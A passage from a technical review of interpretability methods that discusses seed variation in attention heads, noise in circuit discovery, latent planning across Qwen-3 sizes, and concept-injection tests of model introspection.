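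In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models and widest in those with 8 and 12 layers, where the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the network.

A stability of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads recur. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention matrix is the same for every head, and for a prompt of n tokens the cosine can't fall below 1/n. Heads that put most of their attention on the first token will look similar even if they do different work. The score also tends to be higher in layers whose heads resemble each other, because almost any head there is a good match. Bali and colleagues found that heads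 in the middle layers were the most distinct from their neighbours, which probably explains part of the dip.

Bali and colleagues noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, so they compared Adam, a standard optimiser, with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. AdamW clearly made the heads more stable in the deeper models and in all models without MLPs, and barely changed how well the models predicted text. Changing one training setting can therefore make two siblings differ in how reproducible their heads are, even when they perform equally well.

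The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads that write to it, but Bali and colleagues measured its stability with CKA, which has a different chance level from the score they used for heads. They also found that unstable heads tended to matter more for performance in later layers, although the correlations were small and noisy. If this holds in larger models, some of the heads a circuit depends on most will be among the hardest to find again in a second run.

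### Answers, probes and outliers in PolyPythias

The PolyPythias runs show how much seeds matter for behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that runs of the same size gave to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of questions on which two runs agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On a quiz with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that the runs agree on 62.5% of questions. A researcher who collects the questions that a target gets right and its sibling gets wrong will therefore include many that would also separate two seeds of the same model.

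Probe results varied much less across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment, and the scores followed similar courses for all seeds at a given model size. A few seeds may be enough to support a claim about what a probe can read from a model, but many more are needed to show which head does a particular job.

Two of the ten runs at 410M were outliers. Their training loss spiked, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. If EleutherAI had released only one of these runs, researchers could easily have mistaken its poor results for an effect of scale. Researchers can't use the suite to determine whether the initial weights or the data order matters more, since each seed changes both. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group that trained ten 7B models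 with different seeds, but its checkpoints are not public.

### Repeated circuit discovery in one model

Circuit discovery can find different circuits even in a single set of weights. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43.

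In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) traced this variation to individual connections. They measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on each test sentence for indirect object identification. The standard deviation across sentences was often about half the mean. With attribution patching, which approximates these effects with less compute, it often exceeded the mean.

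They then repeated circuit discovery on altered data, using three tasks and three models.

| Change to the data | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same examples with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Generating new examples | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of examples on which the circuit and the whole model give different answers. Oddly, resampling old examples does more damage than generating new ones, possibly because a resampled dataset repeats some examples and contains only about 63% of the originals. The last row is not fully comparable because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement.

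Changing the settings of the discovery method could leave almost no overlap between the circuits it found. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one configuration found 10 connections and another found 28. They shared only three, an overlap of 0.086, although both circuits had an error of about 0.2. For indirect object identification, the lowest overlap with the reference circuit was 0.071. The circuits with that overlap had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of examples, so their low overlap is weak evidence about how much working circuits differ.

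Circuits varied more in the two Llama models than in GPT-2 small, so a researcher has to measure this variation separately in the target and the sibling. If circuit discovery is less reliable in the larger model, an estimate of the variation based on the sibling will be too low.

### Different circuits that do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits that differ in structure also differ in what they do. The task is to copy a word from earlier in a sequence of random words. The study divides words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training text and adds a fifth condition with words sampled according to frequency. It extracts three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, drawing new words each time.

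| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

In the 1.4B model, repeated circuit extractions with words from the same frequency band overlap by only 0.385. The overlap of 0.366 between circuits for rare and common words is therefore not strong evidence of separate mechanisms. Keeping the frequency band the same still leaves 97% of the rare-common shortfall from perfect overlap.

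The overlap within a band also falls as the models grow, so no fixed threshold suits every size. Some of this drop is due to chance. If two random circuits each contain a share p of all connections, their expected overlap is about p / (2 − p). The 70M circuits keep 31% of the connections and the 1.4B circuits keep 2.8%, so the overlap expected by chance is about 0.18 and 0.01 respectively.

The small remaining differences between bands are statistically reliable in all five models but barely affect what the circuits can do. A circuit extracted using one set of words worked equally well on the words used for another extraction from the same band. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also added the connections unique to one band to those common to all conditions, and found that the added connections helped with other bands 81% to 97% as much as with their own. A structural difference can therefore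 be larger than the variation between repeated extractions without indicating a different mechanism.

A positive control confirmed that the tests can detect separate mechanisms. The study trained ten small transformers in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules, and direct ablations showed that six of these used different components for each rule. In those six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and circuits for different rules by 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their size. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

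This transfer test is much harder to use between siblings because it requires both models to have the same connections. Two checkpoints from one run meet this requirement, as do a base model and its post-trained version. A model with a different width or seed has no counterpart for a particular connection, so the researcher has to compare the roles of heads instead.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends extracting the circuit at least three times per condition, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections that most extractions select. This takes a lot of compute, about 736 GPU-hours for the paper's 75 circuits, or almost ten per circuit.

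### Overlap between unrelated tasks

High overlap between two models' circuits can be as misleading as low overlap. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, in five models. For each example, they took the top 10% of attention heads and MLPs, then kept the components that appeared in at least half the examples. With one discovery method, circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Two random sets, each containing 10% of the components, would overlap by about 0.05.

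The circuits were necessary for most tasks but not specific to them. With the same discovery method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Most of the shared components were MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components in all six circuits were MLPs, and these 14 probably do general work for any text. Addition was an exception, because removing the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

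The discovery method affected the circuits more than the task did. When Li and Subramani used two methods on the same task, the circuits had an overlap of only 0.23. Someone who compares a published circuit in the target with a new circuit found in the sibling by another method could easily mistake the disagreement between methods for a difference between the models.

Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more task-specific, but they varied widely between examples of the same task. Removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered performance by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, but the neurons that recurred across a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. A target and sibling may therefore seem to share a circuit of heads and MLPs because both have general-purpose parts, or seem to have different neuron circuits because these vary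 between examples even within one model. A useful check is to extract a circuit for an unrelated task in the sibling. If it overlaps with the target's circuit as much as the sibling's circuit for the original task does, the match isn't specific.

### Comparing numbers in the Qwen family

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, looked for a shared circuit in four Qwen models, one Llama model and one Gemma model. The models answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", and all six were at least 98% accurate. None of the siblings lacked the ability, so they served as replications.

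Each head was scored by patching its output from a question whose answer was yes into the same question with the numbers swapped. The score is the share of the difference in logits that this restored.

| Model | Layers | Strongest head (layer, head) | Relative depth | Score | Next head's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17,1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24,5 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
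| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22,5 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18,15 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 15,4 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 25,8 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In Trott's terms, the Qwen models agree in function and relative position but not in absolute position. A researcher who looked for head 24,5 in every model would have found the circuit in only one. Bhardia and colleagues also report that the heads connect similarly across the family, with an earlier head feeding the important ones. Their evidence for this is strongest in the two smallest models, where such connections had effects of 0.10 to 0.25. In the 4B and 7B models, the strongest connections they list have effects of only 0.02 and 0.06.

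The paper concludes that Llama and Gemma both solve the task differently from Qwen2.5-7B, with the computation spread over more components. The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, where the strongest head stands out from the second strongest more clearly than in Qwen2.5-7B.

The other evidence comes from principal component analysis. In the Qwen models, the first two principal components of the residual stream separated yes from no only after the layer with the strongest head, which suggests that this head creates the signal. In Llama and Gemma, they separated the answers earlier. But two components can easily miss a signal that is already present in other directions, so probing every layer would better test where the answer first appears.

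Bhardia and colleagues had one run of each model, so we don't know whether two Llama models trained from different seeds would differ as much as Llama and Qwen do. The agreement among the Qwen models doesn't have this problem, since chance differences between runs would make agreement less likely. But that agreement may come from their shared training text rather than from a general tendency of transformers to solve the task this way.

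### A noise floor for sibling comparisons

These results support counting a circuit difference between target and sibling only if, at a minimum, it exceeds both the differences between seeds of the same size and the differences between repeated extractions from the same run. The comparison between seeds is usually stricter, because it includes extraction noise as well as real differences between the runs.

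Suppose a researcher trains a large and a small model with four seeds each and extracts each model's circuit for indirect object identification. The two sizes have no connections in common, so the researcher describes each circuit as a list of connections between head roles, such as "duplicate-token head to S-inhibition head", and computes the overlap between the lists.

| Comparison | Average overlap |
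|---|---|
| Two extractions from the same run | 0.80 |
| Two seeds of the large model | 0.60 |
| Two seeds of the small model | 0.66 |
| A large model and a small model | 0.58 |

The overlap between the two sizes is 0.58. They seem very different if the standard is perfect overlap, which gives a shortfall of 0.42. The shortfall is 0.22 if the standard is the overlap between repeated extractions (0.80), and only 0.05 if it is the average overlap between two seeds of the same size (0.63).

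To test whether a gap of 0.05 could be due to chance, the researcher can shuffle the size labels. There are 35 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four. For each division, the researcher computes how much higher the overlap is within groups than between them. If nine of the 35 divisions, including the real one, give a gap of at least 0.05, the p-value is 9/35, or 0.26, and there is no good evidence that the circuits differ between sizes. If the overlap between sizes were 0.25 instead, the gap would be 0.38, and the real division would probably rank first, with a p-value of 1/35, or 0.03. With only three seeds per size, there are ten divisions, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. Treating the 28 pairs of runs as independent would exaggerate the evidence, because each run appears in seven pairs.

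Random seeds matter just as much when the sibling seems to lack the circuit. If 70% of training runs at the smaller size form the circuit, a single released model has a 30% chance of lacking it. Baherwani and colleagues saw this kind of variation with string repetition in small Pythia models.

Most model families have only one public run at each size, so researchers may have to use a noise floor measured on smaller models such as the PolyPythias. That floor is probably too low for a large target. Bali and colleagues found more variation between seeds in deeper models, and Méloux and colleagues found more variation between extractions in the larger models they tested. A difference barely above that floor is therefore weak evidence that the sibling lacks the target's circuit.

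## Planning ahead in the Qwen-3 family

Few studies follow one mechanism through a whole series of sibling models. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen did so in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which looks for planning in five sizes of Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tested separately whether each model can do a task and whether it contains parts of the mechanism that the largest model uses. The two tests gave different results for the 4B and 8B models. Only one run is public at each size, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between seeds.

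### A rhyme chosen before the line

The study follows up a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line of a rhyming couplet. This suggests that the model considers possible rhymes in advance rather than only at the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model switched to "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" taken from elsewhere into a random sample of 25 poems, the line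 ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

Features for a planned word appeared in only about half of the poems investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the interpretability tool missed some of the features. The same ambiguity affects every null result in the Qwen-3 series.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

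1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word later, with at least one other token in between.
2. **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that prepares for the word.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

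Both conditions are causal, so a probe can't establish either. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could easily predict its future tokens even though writing that sequence takes no planning.

### Transcoders and feature circuits

Tracing a circuit through ordinary MLPs is difficult because an interpretable feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, as Dunefsky and Chlenski explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates one MLP using units that are easier to interpret. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. For an input h, it computes

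z = f(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where z is a long list of feature activations, ĥ is the estimate of the MLP's output, and f sets negative values to zero. Training favours accurate estimates with few active features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose logits it raises. To test the label, they change the feature's activation and add the resulting difference to the MLP's real output.

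A feature circuit shows how these features affect each other on one prompt. The researcher replaces every MLP with its transcoder and adds back the transcoder's error, so that the output stays the same. The researcher also holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values for that prompt. The remaining computation is linear, so the researcher can calculate exactly how much each feature adds to every later feature and to the logits. The method misses any effect a feature has through changing where heads attend. The researcher also can't interpret the errors added back, so a concept that the transcoder failed to learn won't appear in the circuit.

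### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The main task uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected continuation is "an accountant". To choose the right article, the model needs some information about the noun before writing it. The dataset has 458 descriptions of professions and objects: 353 require "a" and 105 require "an". A model that always chose "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen report recall for each article separately. Recall of "an" is the share of the 105 "an" cases where the model chose "an".

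A feature counted as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and was linked to the expected noun. It was linked to the noun if it either raised the noun's logit or responded to the noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

| Model | Recall of "an" | Planning features active in "an" cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Zero | Very few |
| 1.7B | Zero | Very few |
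| 4B | Middling | Many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 8B | Higher, but below 0.8 | Many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14B | Above 0.8 | Many in both cases |

In the 14B model's circuit for the example, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether these planning features matter by setting them to zero in cases the model got right and multiplying them by five in cases it got wrong. Where "an" was correct, zeroing the features made it less probable, and boosting them made it much more probable, including in the 4B and 8B models. Cases that required "a" hardly changed. The models seem to choose "a" by default and need the planning features only to choose "an".

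To check whether any disturbance to the network could have produced the effect, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions on the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally did harm, but boosting them didn't help. This is a useful baseline within each model, though a stricter one would boost features for the wrong noun. If "teacher" features raised the probability of "an" as much as "accountant" features did, the effect would have little to do with planning for a particular word.

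A smaller experiment in Chinese comes close to that stricter test. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as English does in "four head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen took ten sentences that called for different measure words and replaced the planning features of one with those of another. The models then produced the new noun's measure word in 20% to 52.2% of cases, and the rate generally rose with model size. Ten sentences is a small sample, but the result shows that the identity of the planned noun affects which measure word the model produces.

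### Failing the task without lacking the mechanism

A model can choose "a" every time and still have part of the mechanism for choosing "an". Suppose a small model's logit for "an" is 3.5 below its logit for "a" when the noun needs "a", but only 2 below when the noun needs "an". The share of the two articles' combined probability that goes to "an" then rises from 3% to 12%, so the model is using some information about the noun. Recall of "an" is still zero because "a" is more probable in both cases, but comparing the two logits would reveal the partial mechanism.

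The 4B and 8B models seem to have planning features but not to activate them reliably. When these models wrongly chose "a", few such features were active, and boosting the ones that were active helped. Hanna and Ameisen call these models' planning circuits "nascent".

Most of the planning features' influence passes through later features rather than directly to the logit of "an". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effects were much weaker and hurt performance as often as they helped. A sibling's answers could therefore look the same whether it has the planning features but lacks their connections to later features, or has those connections but seldom activates the planning features.

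### Arithmetic without the right verb

In the second task, the model completes short stories such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the answer is "is 1". It has to choose the verb before it writes the number. The 0.6B and 1.7B models failed when the right verb was "is", and the 4B model scored just below chance. The 8B model was perfect, although it often failed on "an", so the size at which planning seems to emerge depends on the task.

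The small models might simply have been unable to subtract. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb and let the model write only the number. Every model gave the right number when the verb was right, and the small models almost always did even when it was wrong, writing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models did much worse with the wrong verb because they tended to choose a number that agreed with it. For example, they often wrote "1" after "is", whatever the correct answer was.

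This rules out a general inability to subtract, but not a delay. When the verb is supplied, the model has one more token in which to finish the subtraction than when it must choose the verb itself. A small model may not have computed the number in time to choose the verb, or it may have computed the number but not used it. Checking whether planning features for the number are active on the word before the verb would help distinguish these cases.

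### Rhyming couplets

Hanna and Ameisen then tested poetry again, using 985 first lines that Qwen-3 32B had written on 43 topics. The 14B model completed about 60% of the couplets with a full rhyme, or 80% if matching vowels also counted. Its circuit differed from the one in the Haiku model. It showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Near the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line caused it to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

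To test for forward planning, researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is substantial given how often they rhyme at all.

If the model plans backward, the new second line should also lead up to the new rhyme better than the old one. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both lines and had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line. But the steering may have been strong enough to produce that rhyme after almost any words, which would hide a difference between the two lines.

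Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *What's the Plan?* by removing the first line as well as the last word, so that only the remaining words of the second line could suggest a rhyme. In all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters and included Qwen-3, the regenerated word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. When they had steered the model towards a different rhyme while it wrote the line, the regenerated word tended to fit that rhyme instead. The first line's topic can't explain this, because only the steering had changed. The effect was weaker in smaller models, but it suggests that the apparent lack of backward planning in the Qwen-3 couplets was partly due to the testing method.

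Maar and colleagues also changed the choice of "a" or "an" in all 23 models by steering towards a different noun at the end of a question. This is weaker evidence of planning because the two nouns in every pair took different articles, so the steering vector could have contained information about the article itself.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested six Qwen-3 models without using transcoders. They replaced the activations at one position, in all layers at once, with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme, and measured how often the second line took the new rhyme.

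| Qwen-3 model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| 4B | 42% | 7% |
| 8B | 53% | 2% |
| 14B | 63% | 7% |
| 32B | 76% | 1% |

The results for the last word are a positive control for those at the line break. In the 32B model, patching can clearly change the rhyme, so the 1% at the line break is good evidence that the model doesn't rely on a plan stored there. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the same intervention at the line break succeeded 67% of the time, so the method can detect such a plan in a model of similar size. In the 0.6B model, even replacing the rhyme word had almost no effect, so the low rate at the line break provides almost no evidence about planning.

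Ma and Rui also disagree with Maar and colleagues about what counts as a plan. Changing the last word of the first line will change the rhyme in any model that can rhyme, including one that uses that word only when it reaches the end of the second line. Maar and colleagues treat the changed rhyme as evidence of forward planning, whereas Ma and Rui describe it as conditioning on the rhyme word. The same Qwen-3 model can therefore be a positive case under one definition and a negative control under the other.

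### Probes that suggest planning

Ma and Rui also trained probes to predict the second line's rhyme word. In the 32B model, the probes were clearly more accurate at the line break than at the first token of the second line, as expected if the model stored a plan there. But patching showed that the model hardly used the information at the line break. The line break may simply have picked up information about the rhyme word by attending to it.

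Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mismatch in prose. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. A probe on the prompt's last token predicted which of four animals the model would choose. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was near 0.6 for the 8B and 32B Qwen-3 models.

They next replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the output changed to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. Usually it didn't change at all. The wording of the sentences also gave little sign that the models were preparing for a particular animal. For example, one model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious. The models could still have stored the plan at other positions, but the information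 the probe found mostly didn't determine the choice.

Probes scored near 0.6 in the 8B model and below 0.5 in the 14B model, so a researcher using them to compare the siblings might have wrongly concluded that planning declines with scale. The causal tests on articles indicate that it increases.

### Whether the transcoders are equally good at every size

The feature counts are comparable between sizes only if the transcoders miss about the same share of concepts in each model. Every transcoder in the series has 163,840 features per layer, which is 160 per dimension in the 0.6B model (width 1,024) and 32 per dimension in the 14B model (width 5,120). If the larger model represents more concepts, its transcoders will probably miss more of them. This would make planning look rarer in the 14B model, so it can't explain why more planning features appeared there.

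A difference in transcoder sparsity could create a false contrast in the expected direction. On mwhanna's download page, *Qwen-3 Transcoders*, the files for the 0.6B, 1.7B and 14B models are labeled "lowl0", but those for the 4B and 8B models aren't. L0 is the number of features active per token, so the label suggests that these three transcoders activate fewer features. The counts for the smallest models may therefore omit some planning features that would have been active under the other setting.

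The 14B model has the same label as the smallest models but still has many active planning features, so the label alone can't explain the contrast between them. The label is a bigger problem for comparing the 1.7B and 4B models, because the sparsity setting may change between these two sizes, where planning features become common. Researchers could check this by reporting each transcoder's reconstruction error and average number of active features, or by retraining the transcoders with matched sparsity. The recall scores don't depend on transcoders, so a difference in sparsity wouldn't affect them.

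### The smaller models as negative controls

The 4B and 8B models fail the first of the four conditions for a sibling control, independent absence. They often choose the wrong article, but they have planning features that influence the choice. A researcher who took their errors as proof that the mechanism was absent, and then found it using transcoders, might wrongly reject the method.

These two models are more useful for comparing each model's successes with its own failures. The model and its transcoders stay the same within each comparison, so neither width nor sparsity can explain why more planning features are active when the model is right. However, the descriptions differ, and some nouns may be harder for the model to guess. Restricting the comparison to nouns that the model can name when asked directly would reduce that problem.

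The 0.6B and 1.7B models come closest to being negative controls. Their failure to choose "an" is weak evidence that they lack the planning mechanism, though it doesn't depend on transcoders. The evidence is weaker still because the base models from 1.7B upwards had higher recall of "an" than the post-trained models, so the 1.7B base model must sometimes have chosen it. Boosting planning features helped larger models only slightly more than smaller ones. The small models may therefore have the later part of the mechanism but seldom activate the first part.

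Qwen-3 0.6B has 28 layers and Qwen-3 14B has 40, so the search covers about 4.6 million features in the smaller model and 6.6 million in the larger one. If the transcoders are similarly sparse, chance matches should be only modestly more common in the larger model.

Sensitivity is easy to test, because the planning features in these models seem to represent the word whether or not the model is planning to write it. A researcher could give the 0.6B model ordinary sentences that contain "accountant" and check whether its transcoders have a feature for the word. If they do, and the feature stays inactive on "Someone who handles financial records is", the null result is informative. If they have no such feature, they couldn't have detected the plan.

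The five sizes are unusually well matched for a commercial family, with the same number of pretraining tokens and the same kind of teacher in post-training. The main remaining problem is vocabulary knowledge. Even when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right article, the smallest models produced the expected noun less often than the larger ones, which did so over 80% of the time, and a model that doesn't retrieve "accountant" can't plan to write it. Every model could do the subtraction in the task with "is" and "are", so that task largely avoids this problem and is better for comparing the smallest models with the 14B model.

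None of the smaller models can show what the method would find by chance in a network as large as the target. A Spanish version of the article task, in which models choose "el" or "la" before 411 nouns, partly fills this gap. No model's recall of "la" exceeded 0.6. Few planning features were active, and intervening on them had little effect, even in the 14B model. So the transcoders that revealed planning for English articles don't reveal it in every task where a model chooses an article. The Spanish task would be a cleaner control with independent evidence that the 14B model doesn't plan in Spanish, since the transcoders could also have missed the relevant features.

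## Detecting injected concepts: when smaller models seemed to lack an ability

A model can fail a planning task and still contain part of the planning mechanism. A similar problem arose when researchers altered models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed a change. The most capable models did best, so smaller and earlier ones seemed unable to detect the changes. Later work found signs of this ability in much smaller models, but also raised doubts about what the test measures in models of any size.

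### The comparison across Claude models

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced a test called concept injection. For a word such as "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The result is a vector v that represents the concept. He told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its network, then added the vector to the residual stream h at one layer,

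h ← h + αv,

where α sets the strength. He asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Seven other production models, going back to Haiku 3, did worse, though some succeeded at times. Among these seven, success did not strongly correlate with general capability. When Lindsey injected nothing, no production model reported an injection in 100 trials.

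The best-matched siblings were unreleased models that Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusals, each from the same pretrained base as a production model. Some often reported injections that hadn't happened, but the unreleased versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 gave significantly more correct reports than false ones. Lindsey also noticed that some older production models were reluctant to take part in these exercises. A low score for one of these older models is therefore weak evidence that it was too small or too early to have the ability.

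He also tested some base models, which had fairly high false positive rates. None scored above zero after he subtracted false positives from correct identifications. He concluded that post-training is key but warned that the set of models was "not well-controlled".

### Why sampled answers can hide an effect

Counting sampled answers can miss an effect in a model that already gives "no" a very high probability. Let d be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If these are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Suppose an injection raises d by 2 in three models with different starting values of d.

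| d before injection | Probability of "yes" before | Probability of "yes" after | Expected extra "yes" answers in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.03 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 10 |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 38 |

The injection shifts the logits equally in all three models. But a researcher who samples 100 answers from the first model has a 97% chance of getting no "yes". This floor effect may lead them to conclude that the injection did nothing. Siblings can easily differ this much before any injection. *The Logit Experiment*, a page of results from a larger test of open models, gives starting values of −15.5 for an 8B model, −25.1 for a 14B model and −2.4 for a 32B model.

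Counting an answer as correct only if it meets several requirements makes weak abilities even harder to see. If an answer has k parts and the model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^k. With ten parts, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises the score from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this kind of scoring can make steady improvement look like an ability that suddenly emerges at scale. Lindsey's requirements aren't independent, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but they have a similar effect, since a model that reliably reports injections but never names the right concept scores zero.

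### A signal in the logits of a 32B model

*Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (Vogel, 2025) found an effect in the logits of an open 32B model that had at first seemed unable to do the task. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in more detail in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected the concept while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, then switched the injection off before asking about it. Any effect on the answer therefore had to come through the keys and values stored from the first turn.

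With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. It raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt also included a document that explained how a transformer could access its earlier internal states and quoted Lindsey's abstract.

The floor effect explains only part of this difference. In logits, the injection caused a shift of about 0.4 with the plain prompt and 4.4 with the document. A shift of 4.4 from the plain prompt's starting point would have given a probability of about 14%, which sampling would have revealed. The document therefore made the model respond much more strongly to the injection. These conversions are rough because the published probabilities are averages over several concepts.

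The reason the document helped is harder to identify. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four ways of describing the injection with six choices of background text, and accuracy ranged from 50.1%, about chance, to 84%. The best combination asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and used meaningless filler as the background text. As they acknowledge, a model could answer the vague question because the concept had become more prominent, without recognising that anyone had intervened.

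The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A researcher who chose the prompt on Qwen and used it on Llama might have concluded that the larger model lacked the ability. In a sibling comparison, it is safer to try the same set of prompts on both models, choose the best one for each, and report each model's score with that prompt on new trials.

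The 32B model also had a signal in its middle and later layers that didn't appear in its final answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found it with the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to activations from earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. They suggest that post-training may have taught the model to deny such experiences, but they didn't test this.

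### Null results from the wrong strength or layer

The newsletter post *Same size, different mind* injected concepts into Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and got no successes in 216 trials at any size. This null result passed all the planned checks. Trials with no injection and with random vectors also produced no successes, and a positive control confirmed that the AI model grading the answers would recognise a good report. The obvious conclusion was that the ability requires a larger model.

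But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model in which others had reported the effect, also scored zero. The injections were roughly 4 to 18 times weaker than Lindsey's and changed the model's next-token probabilities hardly more than random vectors did. The positive control didn't reveal this because it tested only the grading.

At the corrected strength, the Coder model succeeded in 5 of 216 trials, while the chat models still never succeeded. The post attributes the difference between the two 32B models to post-training. This is plausible but uncertain, because the difference has a p-value of about 0.06 even if all the trials are independent, and the trials used only six concepts. The 32B chat model scored zero because it never named the right concept, but it reported an injection in 47% of the injected trials and in none of the controls.

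The choice of layer may explain conflicting results on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials and suggests that the ability depends on Anthropic's post-training. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into the same model. Depending on the layer, the model reported an injection in 4.3% to 31.7% of usable answers and named the right concept in 0.7% to 12.9%.

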